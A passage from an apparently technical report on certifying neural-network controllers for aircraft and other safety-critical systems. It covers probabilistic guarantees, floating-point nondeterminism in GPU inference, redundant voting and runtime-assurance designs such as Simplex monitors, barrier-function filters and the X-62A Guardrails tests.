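| Badings and colleagues | Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | Up to 90 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | XV-15 tilt-rotor | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
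| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion, a mathematical test system | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

These are lower bounds, and the controllers may do much better. In simulation, the tilt-rotor controller succeeded every time. But the proof for the most realistic system in the table allows one failure in 20 attempts, while the aviation target is one failure in a billion hours.

The number of state variables is the other obstacle. For geometric Brownian motion, the computing time rose from 14 seconds with two variables to 32 hours with five, a factor of about 20 for each additional variable. A quadrotor model typically has 12, and verifying it would take millions of years at the same rate of growth. The contraction certificate for 10 variables avoids this growth, but it proves a different property and gives no failure probability. For now, supermartingale proofs suit controllers with a narrow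 task, such as holding the pitch angle, where a model with two to four variables may be enough.

### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling states instead of dividing the whole space into cells gives a weaker guarantee for larger systems, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A PAC guarantee gives a limit on the share of cases in which the claim may be false and the confidence that the true share is within that limit.

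Kong and colleagues checked the conditions on V at a million random states of a 10-dimensional system, which took 94 seconds. If the conditions hold everywhere, the probability of success is at least 99.9994%. The samples show, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions fail in at most 0.013% of the state space. If a 50 Hz controller visited states in the same proportions as the samples, it could still reach states where the conditions fail up to about 23 times an hour. Reducing that bound to once in a billion hours would take around 2 × 10¹⁶ samples.

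Cao and colleagues sampled whole simulated runs of their small policies, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. They accepted a policy if, with 99% confidence, it broke a safety limit or performed below its promised level in at most 1% of runs. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01. The number of runs needed depends on the permitted failure rate but not on the number of state variables, so the method worked for a quadrotor with 12. To show a failure rate of at most one in a billion with the same confidence takes 4.6 billion runs without a failure.

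### The gap between the model and the real system

All these guarantees apply to a model. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that a certificate may no longer be valid if the real environment differs from the model that engineers fixed at design time.

Some of the policies Cao and colleagues tested added a network's output to that of a conventional linear controller. For the quadrotor, all five network sizes of this type passed the statistical check at both 50 and 100 Hz, while plain networks passed less often. This ranking did not hold on the real quadrotor, where the best plain network completed its course but the best combined policies crashed at both frequencies. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the linear controller, which relied on an inaccurate model. In a simulation based on the manufacturer's model, where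 the mismatch was small, the combined policies did better than the plain ones, in line with the check.

In the pitch example, the probability of failure is very sensitive to the size of the disturbance. With a combined disturbance of 0.1 degrees per cycle, the exact probability of a 2.5-degree error within an hour is about 10⁻²², far below the certified bound. If the disturbance is 0.15 degrees, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 60 times the target. The certificate does not cover this case, because its conditions hold only for disturbances up to about 0.138 degrees. The calculation also assumes that gusts follow a normal distribution even at extremes that nobody has measured.

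Engineers can allow for some of this in advance. In the example, they could certify the controller for 0.13 degrees when they expect 0.1. If the real system differs from the model only in a known set of states, part of the guarantee may still hold. Suppose V is at least 1,000 throughout that set. The system behaves as modelled until it enters the set, so the probability that it ever enters is at most 1 in 1,000, however it behaves inside. *VeRecycle* (2025) is about recovering guarantees from existing certificates after such changes.

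Other replies use data collected during operation. Giacobbe and colleagues test whether V falls on average, with a limit on the probability of false alarms. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, correct the model. While a 38-gram quadrotor flies, a neural network learns the difference between the predicted and the actual motion and updates its estimate twice a second. A second program compares recent estimates with what happened and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to calculate a margin of error. The controller then chooses commands that satisfy a barrier condition for every model within this margin. In their experiment, the quadrotor flew figures of eight between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

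Conformal prediction makes the guarantee less dependent on the original model, but it can't meet aviation's targets. It needs roughly 1/α observations to give a margin that holds with probability 1 − α. A 1% chance of error requires about a hundred observations, which a quadrotor collects in seconds. A one-in-a-billion chance requires about a billion, which takes more than seven months at 50 observations a second, and the wind will have changed long before then.

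## Different outputs from the same input: arithmetic and hardware

The proofs in the last section treat a policy as an exact mathematical function. A computer approximates that function, because it rounds the result of almost every operation. The rounding can depend on the hardware, the compiler and even what else the computer is running, so a policy that draws no random numbers may still give two different commands for the same observation. This is the other half of premise 2, the claim that test results do not carry over to the deployed system. Engineers can remove most of these differences or prove that they are too small to matter.

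### The order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent lie 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect after rounding:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them on a computer in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

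Neural networks consist largely of sums. In the ACAS Xu network, most hidden units add up 50 products and a bias. A simple program on one core adds them in the same order every time, but a parallel processor may divide a sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU program that adds four numbers a, b, c and d in each row of a table. With one row, the program computes (a + b) + (c + d) on two cores. With four rows, there is enough work for both cores, so a single core computes each row's sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. For the numbers 1, 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, whose exact sum is 2, two cores give 0 and one core gives 1.

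Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the order of additions affects the final bits more than anything else. The final bits also depend on the precision of the partial sums and on whether the processor rounds a multiply-add once at the end or after each of its two operations.

### Atomic additions, compilers and batch sizes

An atomic addition lets many cores add to the same memory location without overwriting one another. The cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish, so two runs of the same program on the same data can give different sums. Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model typically needs no atomic additions during inference, so they are mostly not the reason that language models' answers vary, although people often blame them. When the company repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a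 GPU, every result had the same bits.

Compilers are a more common source of differences. NVIDIA's TensorRT, which prepares trained networks for the company's GPUs, can time several kernels (GPU programs) for the same operation and keep the fastest. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, random variation in the timings can change which of several similarly fast kernels it picks, and different kernels usually add numbers in different orders. As a result, two builds of the same network typically don't give bit-identical results.

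A driver update can also change the output bits, as Yang and colleagues point out, because the driver sometimes translates a program into machine code only when loading it. NVIDIA's translation software is proprietary, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) note in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean. An applicant therefore can't inspect the software to rule out such a change.

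When a server processes several requests together, the batch size can change the results, because many kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. This is an extreme case, since large positive and negative products mostly cancel, which makes the rounding errors large relative to the sum. Repeating each calculation gave the same result, but on a real server a user's result would change with the number of other users.

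### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-235B 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the most likely next token instead of sampling at random. The 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

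The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for all sizes. Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, was harder because the text keeps growing. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to keep the GPU busy, but use a different number of parts when the GPU has other requests. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead, so the same 1,000 tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

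A robot that runs its policy on its own computer usually processes one observation at a time, so its batch size never changes. The problem returns if several robots share a server.

### Later work on deterministic inference

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Inference took 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended the new mode mainly for debugging.

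*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. A second computation, which always uses batches of the same shape, recalculates a few dozen tokens at a time. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests never need a correction. However, the corrections make the computing time vary, which creates a new problem for a hard real-time controller.

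Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests during token generation, so that the standard kernels always split their sums the same way. This suits real-time control better because it also makes the workload more uniform. The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the restriction on the number of GPUs by combining all partial sums in a fixed binary tree.

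| Source | Measurement | Standard inference | Deterministic inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 26 s | 42 s with batch-invariant kernels |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second for 11 requests | 931 | 415 with batch-invariant kernels |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms with batch-invariant kernels, 32.6 ms with padding |

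Adding numbers in a fixed order need not be slow. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, but a balanced tree, which adds neighbouring pairs and then pairs of the results, needs only about log₂ n steps with enough cores. Yang and colleagues built this order into a compiler for GPU programs, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their speed with a free choice of order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels for an entire large language model with minimal loss of speed.

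A system can remain nondeterministic even after the batch problem is fixed. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. They changed the batches, split prompts into pieces of different lengths and reused stored results from earlier requests. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. For example, none of the 90 comparisons matched when vLLM's batch-invariant mode processed a prompt in different pieces.

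Qin and colleagues then built an inference program with a machine-checked proof that such variations cannot change the scores. All 5,488 comparisons across seven models matched bit for bit. Their program generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the standard modes. The proof relies on the compiler being correct, and it does not show that the scores are right, because a system that always makes the same mistake also satisfies their definition of determinism.

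### Small errors and close choices

A rounding difference hardly matters if the output is a continuous command and the control loop is stable. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) proves that the rounding error of an example controller with three state variables is at most 0.146 in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0000174 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Suppose that differences in rounding change the pitch controller's command by at most 0.00002 degrees. Two aircraft start in the same state and meet the same gusts, but their computers round differently. In the earlier example, each cycle multiplied a pitch error by 0.9, and each degree of elevator added 0.1 degrees to the next error. The pitch angles of the two aircraft can therefore never differ by more than

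0.1 × 0.00002 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.00002 degrees.

The random draws in that example had a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, about 15,000 times as large as the rounding difference.

A tiny numerical difference can have a large effect when a policy chooses between near-equal options. If the policy of the drone flying towards the mast gives "left" a score of 0.5000001 and "right" a score of 0.5000000, a change in the seventh decimal place can reverse the choice and move the command from −20 to +20 degrees. The two flights then have little in common. Small differences can also change a language model's output. Gond and colleagues compared answers generated with and without varying batches, and many agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first different token, most had almost no further consecutive matches, because each token depends on the ones before it. A robot policy that generates its commands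 or reasoning as tokens can diverge in the same way.

If each computer's scores are within δ of the exact values, two computers can choose differently only when the exact scores of the best two options are within 2δ of each other. Such close choices are rare, and engineers can recognise them. Either option may be safe, because the network scores them about equally, but developers have to test both. They also have to stop the drone from switching back and forth, which they can do with a rule that changes sides only when the other side is better by a clear margin. Even with this rule, two computers can differ on whether the margin has been reached.

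### Fixed order, integers and a frozen build

The simplest way to get repeatable results is to fix the order of the additions in ordinary code for one core. Programs like those that Pearce and colleagues and the ACETONE tool generate already do this, provided the compiler is not allowed to reorder floating-point operations. However, they give up the speed that parallel hardware would offer. Standard software libraries can also guarantee repeatable results, but only under strict conditions. As Yang and colleagues explain, Intel's oneMKL requires the same executable, processor instructions and number of threads, and fixing the instructions can more than halve its speed.

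The order in which integers are added does not affect the result as long as no sum overflows. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, therefore gives repeatable sums if the program keeps the partial sums exact and rounds only at the end. Fifty products of 8-bit integers add up to at most 819,200 in absolute value, which fits into 32 bits. Fifty products of 16-bit integers can overflow 32 bits, so their sum needs a wider accumulator.

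Fixed-point arithmetic also greatly shortened the racing-car network's proved running time, but it reduces accuracy. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the resulting error for each unit and layer of a network. According to *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017), too few digits can worsen a controller's behaviour and eventually make the control loop unstable.

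Floating-point numbers can also be summed exactly. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2,098-bit accumulator can hold any sum of 64-bit floating-point numbers without rounding, but such methods take several times as much work.

Developers can also compile the network once, test that build on the chosen hardware and install the same file on every aircraft. This prevents the compiler from choosing different kernels later, but developers still have to check that the build always gives the same output for the same input. In the forum post *TensorRT EfficientNMS plugin FP16 inconsistent(but valid) results*, a user reports that one saved build gave slightly different outputs for the same images. The user saw the problem in 16-bit but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The test results also apply only to the platform tested. If the manufacturer discontinues the chip or the driver needs a security update,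 developers have to repeat the tests or prove that the new chip or driver is equivalent.

Yang and colleagues have automated part of that proof. Their program compares two compiled GPU kernels without running them and reports them as equivalent only if they must return the same bits. It sometimes fails to identify equivalent kernels, which is safe but requires extra testing.

### A proved tolerance

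Engineers can also allow the bits to differ and prove a limit on the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of one operation is at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, relative to its result (leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers). For a sum of n products, the total error is at most

nu/(1 − nu) · Σ |wᵢxᵢ|,

where wᵢ are the weights and xᵢ the inputs. For 50 products, this is about three millionths of the sum of their absolute values. The bound holds for every order of addition, so one proof covers all the kernels that round each operation in the standard way.

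The next layer multiplies these errors by its own weights and adds new ones. For a small policy, a program can compute a bound on the accumulated error through every layer. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural networks within rounding tolerances, treats this as impractical for deep models. It bounds the error of each operation separately and also uses thresholds based on measured differences. For a certificate, these thresholds are weaker evidence than a proved bound.

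Tracking the bound through many control cycles is even harder. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The intervals widen from step to step, and enclosing one 1,000-step solution required 163-bit precision. Proving that every permitted command keeps the aircraft safe is usually easier than proving that two computers will fly it along the same path.

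The certificates in the last section need such a tolerance too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes inputs for which two verification programs gave wrong guarantees because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that a proof about the exact function may not cover every output of the deployed network. A proof that follows the deployed program's exact sequence of operations and roundings would cover them all.

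In the pitch example, the worst-case proof for clipped draws bounded the pitch error at 1.2 degrees with no margin. A rounding error of 0.00002 degrees in the command adds at most 0.000002 degrees to the pitch error in each cycle. Raising the limit to 1.20002 degrees is enough to repair the proof.

### The trained model and the deployed model

Developers usually train a network on GPUs with software such as PyTorch and deploy it on different hardware. Before deployment, they may round the weights to fewer digits, remove weights that have little effect and translate the network into another programming language. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this transition. Test results from the trained model apply to the aircraft only if the deployed model behaves the same way.

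*Towards AI-based applications certification*, a summary of work at the French research institute ANITI, describes ARP6983, guidance for machine learning in aviation. Under ARP6983, the implementation process has to preserve the trained model's meaning on the final hardware and make it possible to calculate the worst-case execution time (WCET). One way to do this is to write down the trained network's exact operations and weights, generate code from that description and check each translation. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, describes plans for an open-source tool that labels each layer identically in the model and the generated code. Every step, including training, must be repeatable with recorded settings and random seeds.

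If developers deliberately change the network, for instance by rounding its weights to 8 bits, they have to show that its outputs still meet the required quality. They can start by running the original test data on the final hardware, but average accuracy can hide a few large errors. For a controller, they also need to run the deployed version in a closed loop, because an error that persists over many cycles can do more harm than a larger one that lasts one cycle.

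### Bit flips

Radiation can also change a computer's output. When a high-energy particle strikes a chip, it can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit changes the weight by 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸.

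On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports Airbus's warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt data. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. SIDC's *Single Event Upset* lists a bit flip as the most likely cause, but Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that researchers were unsure whether the Sun was responsible.

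Bit flips also affect conventional software. Engineers can remove rounding differences from a design, but they can't prevent every particle strike, so they estimate how often flips occur and include them in the calculation of random hardware failures. SCSC (2026), the newsletter of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, cites aviation guidance that names error detection and correction as the most common protection. Memory with this feature stores extra bits that let it repair a damaged value. Since a deployed network's weights never change, a program can also check them regularly against a stored checksum.

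Redundant computers reduce the remaining risk, but a solar storm affects all of them at once. If it raises each computer's failure rate a hundredfold, two are about 10,000 times as likely to fail in the same hour during the storm.

### Voting between redundant computers

In a common arrangement, three computers, or channels, calculate each command and a voter compares the results. If all three run the same repeatable program on the same inputs and internal state, any difference in the bits reveals a fault. The channels therefore have to exchange their sensor readings and agree on one set of values before each cycle. If the policy draws random numbers, the channels also need the same draws.

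If the hardware, the builds or the sensor readings differ, healthy channels will disagree slightly and the voter needs a tolerance. A tolerance that is too narrow causes false alarms. At 50 Hz, one false alarm per million comparisons would shut down a healthy channel about every six hours. If the tolerance is too wide, a faulty channel can send wrong commands undetected.

The lower limit for the tolerance comes from a calculation. Suppose that each pitch command is within 0.00002 degrees of its exact value, that the channels' sensor readings can differ by 0.05 degrees and that the network's Lipschitz constant is 3. Two healthy channels can then differ by up to

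3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.00002 = 0.15004 degrees.

The upper limit is the largest lasting error in the command that the aircraft can safely withstand. If that is 1 degree, engineers can justify any tolerance between the lower and upper limits. If it is 0.1 degrees, no tolerance works, and the channels have to share their sensor readings.

For continuous commands, the voter can also send the middle of the three values. If only one channel is faulty, this value always lies between two healthy commands or equals one of them. But it can be unsafe when a policy chooses between separate options. Near the mast, one healthy channel may command −20 degrees and the other +20. If the faulty channel commands 3 degrees, the voter sends that value and the drone flies into the mast. A tolerance wide enough to accept both healthy commands would also accept the faulty one.

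The channels can avoid this by voting before they choose. They exchange their scores for "left" and "right", take the middle value for each option and apply the same rule to the same numbers, so all healthy channels choose the same side. Voting of either kind protects only against faults that affect a minority of the channels. If all three run the same network, any error that training left in its weights affects all of them, and voting cannot correct it.

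## Runtime assurance: a verified monitor and a backup controller

A second controller of a different kind can keep an error in a network's weights from causing an accident. In runtime assurance, a verified monitor leaves an unverified policy in control while this is safe and otherwise switches to a verified backup. Engineers have to prove that the monitor always switches in time and that the backup can always handle the situation it takes over, but they don't have to prove that the policy itself is safe.

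Fighter aircraft already use this arrangement, with the pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, but a similar system could supervise one. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks.

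### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Lui Sha described the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, presents Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

A Simplex system has four parts. The policy proposes a command in each cycle, and the backup controller computes a safe one. The monitor decides whether the policy may stay in control, which doesn't require knowing how the policy works internally. The switch then sends one of the two commands to the actuators. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

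The guarantee must hold whatever the policy does, so it doesn't depend on how the policy works. If a command is late, the switch sends the backup's command, so only the monitor, the switch and the backup need proven time bounds. If the policy samples an unusual command, or rounds differently on a new chip, the monitor checks the resulting command as it would any other. The monitor and the backup can be conventional programs that engineers trace to written requirements. Hobbs and colleagues note that developers can change the policy without repeating the safety proof. They also warn that runtime assurance doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the policy.

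ASTM International published F3269-17, a standard practice for such designs in unmanned aircraft, which uses the term "complex function" for an unverified component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the goal as a standard that the FAA would accept as sufficient for changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second version of the standard also allows for filters, which correct commands instead of switching controllers.

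The standard covers designs with several backups. An aircraft might have one for avoiding the ground, one for avoiding other aircraft and one for staying out of no-fly zones, and two of them may require different manoeuvres at once. One experimental system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid a hill. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues expect it to cost more and take longer to develop.

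### The recoverable set

According to Cofer, a monitor can check the network's inputs (do they resemble the training data?), its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole system. Only the system's state shows directly whether an accident can still be avoided.

A system can obey every safety limit now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs the recoverable set R, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R by two properties: every state in R obeys the safety limits, and if the backup takes over in R, the system stays in R from then on.

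The backup also needs time to take effect. Let Δ be the longest time this can take, including the wait for the monitor's next check, the check itself, the switch and the response of the actuators. If the system is in state x, the policy may stay in control only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could reach within Δ under any command the policy can send and any disturbance the engineers allow for. A simple way to meet this condition is to shrink R by a margin equal to the fastest possible change of the state multiplied by Δ.

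Engineers can derive an explicit formula for R before operation. In each cycle, the monitor predicts the next state under the policy's command and tests whether it lies in R. This takes very little computation, but formulas for systems with many state variables are hard to find and often leave out much of the true recoverable set.

The alternative is an implicit description, in which the monitor predicts the next state and then simulates the backup from there. It accepts the policy's command if the simulated path obeys all the limits and ends in a small set of states where the system can remain indefinitely. This backup set might contain the stationary states of a car, the states of an aeroplane on a holding circle, or a family of safe orbits for a spacecraft. If the monitor simulates ten seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, it always computes 100 steps, so engineers can bound its running time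 much as they would for a small feed-forward network. A longer simulation makes more states usable but gives model errors more time to accumulate.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. The monitor checks each plan that the backup proposes and stores the latest one that passed. If the next plan fails, the system follows the stored one. In one case study, this design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs of this kind that also fall back on a stored safe plan when the computation runs out of time.

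### A train that has to stop

Suppose a neural policy drives a train at 40 m/s (144 km/h) towards a point that the train must not pass. The backup applies the brakes, which slow the train by 0.8 m/s every second. The braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 40²/(2 × 0.8) = 1,000 m.

Monitoring, switching and the build-up of brake force take 2.3 seconds in total. If the train keeps its speed during this time, it covers another 40 × 2.3 = 92 m. The monitor therefore has to act while at least 1,092 m remain.

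The policy's latency and randomness do not affect this distance, even if the policy takes three seconds for each inference or draws a new throttle setting at random every 20 ms. The calculation does assume that the train doesn't speed up before the brakes take hold. If the motors accelerate it at 0.3 m/s² for the full 2.3 seconds, the distance grows to 1,128 m. This increase depends on the strength of the motors, which engineers can measure, and the monitor can avoid most of it by cutting the power at once.

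The result is much more sensitive to the state of the track and the sensors.

| Change in the assumptions | Distance the monitor must allow |
|---|---|
| None | 1,092 m |
| The policy accelerates until the brakes take hold | 1,128 m |
| The reaction takes one second longer | 1,132 m |
| The train is 1 m/s faster than measured | 1,145 m |
| The track descends by 1 m in every 100 m | 1,232 m |
| Wet rails reduce braking to 0.6 m/s² | 1,425 m |

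A monitor that assumes dry rails on a wet day intervenes 333 m too late. Most of the work in a safety case for this train would therefore concern the brakes, rails, gradients and speed sensors, with little needed on the neural network.

### Returning control to the policy

Once the backup has taken over, the designers must decide when the policy gets control back. In an unlatched design, the policy returns as soon as its commands pass the check. Near the edge of the recoverable set, this can cause chatter, in which the backup brakes, the policy accelerates a moment later, and the backup brakes again. Chatter wears out actuators and makes passengers uncomfortable. Rapid switching can also destabilize a system that would be stable under either controller alone, for the same reason that the order of punctual and missed commands matters.

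In a latched design, the backup stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other designs wait for a person to reset the computer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control when the system is both safe and stable.

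*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in a traditional Simplex system, the backup stays in control forever after the first switch. This is simple to verify, but it means one bad command permanently removes the policy from control. The paper's design returns control to the neural network and retrains it during operation so that it proposes fewer unsafe commands. Retraining would invalidate test results for the network, but not a guarantee that depends only on the monitor and the backup.

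### Filters that correct each command

A filter changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires. If u_p is the policy's command and x the state of the system, the filter sends the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_p‖²

subject to aᵢ(x) · u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety condition i,

with u inside the range of the actuators. If u_p meets all the conditions, the filter sends it unchanged.

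The conditions usually come from a control barrier function h. It works like the barrier certificates described earlier, except that the filter enforces the condition in every cycle instead of relying on a proof that the policy meets it. For the train, ignoring the reaction time, h can be the remaining distance d minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/1.6. Requiring dh/dt ≥ −0.1h limits the acceleration u to

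u ≤ 0.8 × (0.1h/v − 1).

At 40 m/s, the filter blocks any further acceleration when 1,400 m remain. It requires braking of at least 0.4 m/s² at 1,200 m and full braking of 0.8 m/s² at 1,000 m. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² at 1,200 m, the filter sends −0.4 m/s² instead. If the policy is already braking at 0.5 m/s², the filter passes its command through unchanged. A switch would intervene later and then brake at full force.

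This optimisation has to finish in every cycle, unlike an occasional switch to a ready-made command. Pan and colleagues, for example, solve it 100 times a second on their small quadrotor, so each solution can take at most 10 ms. Learning runs separately, so it does not delay the control loop.

With a single condition and no actuator limits, the solution has a formula:

u = u_p + max(0, −(a · u_p + b)) · a/‖a‖².

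A program that evaluates this formula does nearly the same arithmetic every time. With several conditions, the filter generally needs a solver that repeats its calculations until the answer is accurate enough. Designers can limit the repetitions, but then they need a fallback command to send if the solver hasn't finished. They also need one if no command meets all the conditions, which can happen after an unexpected gust pushes the system out of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, so engineers who use a filter may still have to build one.

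Researchers disagree about whether filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues list the absence of chatter as an advantage of filters over switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chatter as a drawback of filters and recommends Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power. Both views may be right. In theory the filter's command changes gradually, but a real filter acts only at fixed intervals, so the system can repeatedly overshoot the edge of the safe set and need correcting.

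A third option is to blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use

u = (1 − λ)u_p + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h)),

where u_b is the backup's command and β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. Their h comes from simulating the backup, as in an implicit Simplex monitor. Far from the limits, λ is almost zero and the policy has full control. When βh falls to 0.7, each command counts for about half, and at the edge of the safe set only the backup counts. This avoids the optimisation and its uncertain running time. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blend keeps the system in the safe set, but the proof assumes an exact model and a command that changes continuously with the state.

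### Taxiing, collision avoidance and the X-62A

Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, presented an early demonstration of runtime assurance for a learned component in 2020. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the estimate guided the steering. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) starts from the premise that existing methods could not certify such a network.

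Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line independently of the network. One used satellite positioning, one detected the painted line with conventional image processing and one added up measured accelerations. A selector chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A contingency manager then commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The developers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs match them.

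To provoke errors, the team trained the network badly. One version, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the light is different. Another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These trials show that the architecture can contain a bad network's errors, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The project next turned to collision avoidance, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 paper on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

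Airbus's hybrid version of ACAS Xu backs up the neural networks with a table, called a safety net, that takes over where their advice may be unsafe. Engineers can find these situations before flight by comparing the networks with the original tables, so in flight the monitor only has to look up whether the current situation is one of them. If the networks were unreliable in 2% of the entries of a 2-gigabyte table, the safety net would need about 40 megabytes. The design inherits any mistakes in the original tables, and the networks and the safety net depend on the same measurements of the other aircraft.

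Singletary and colleagues tested their blended controller, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Learned agents flew this aircraft in mock dogfights in 2023, with safety pilots on board as the final backup. In the Guardrails tests, by contrast, a human pilot tried to break the limits and the software prevented it.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. Guardrails used a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre to enforce boundaries on the map.

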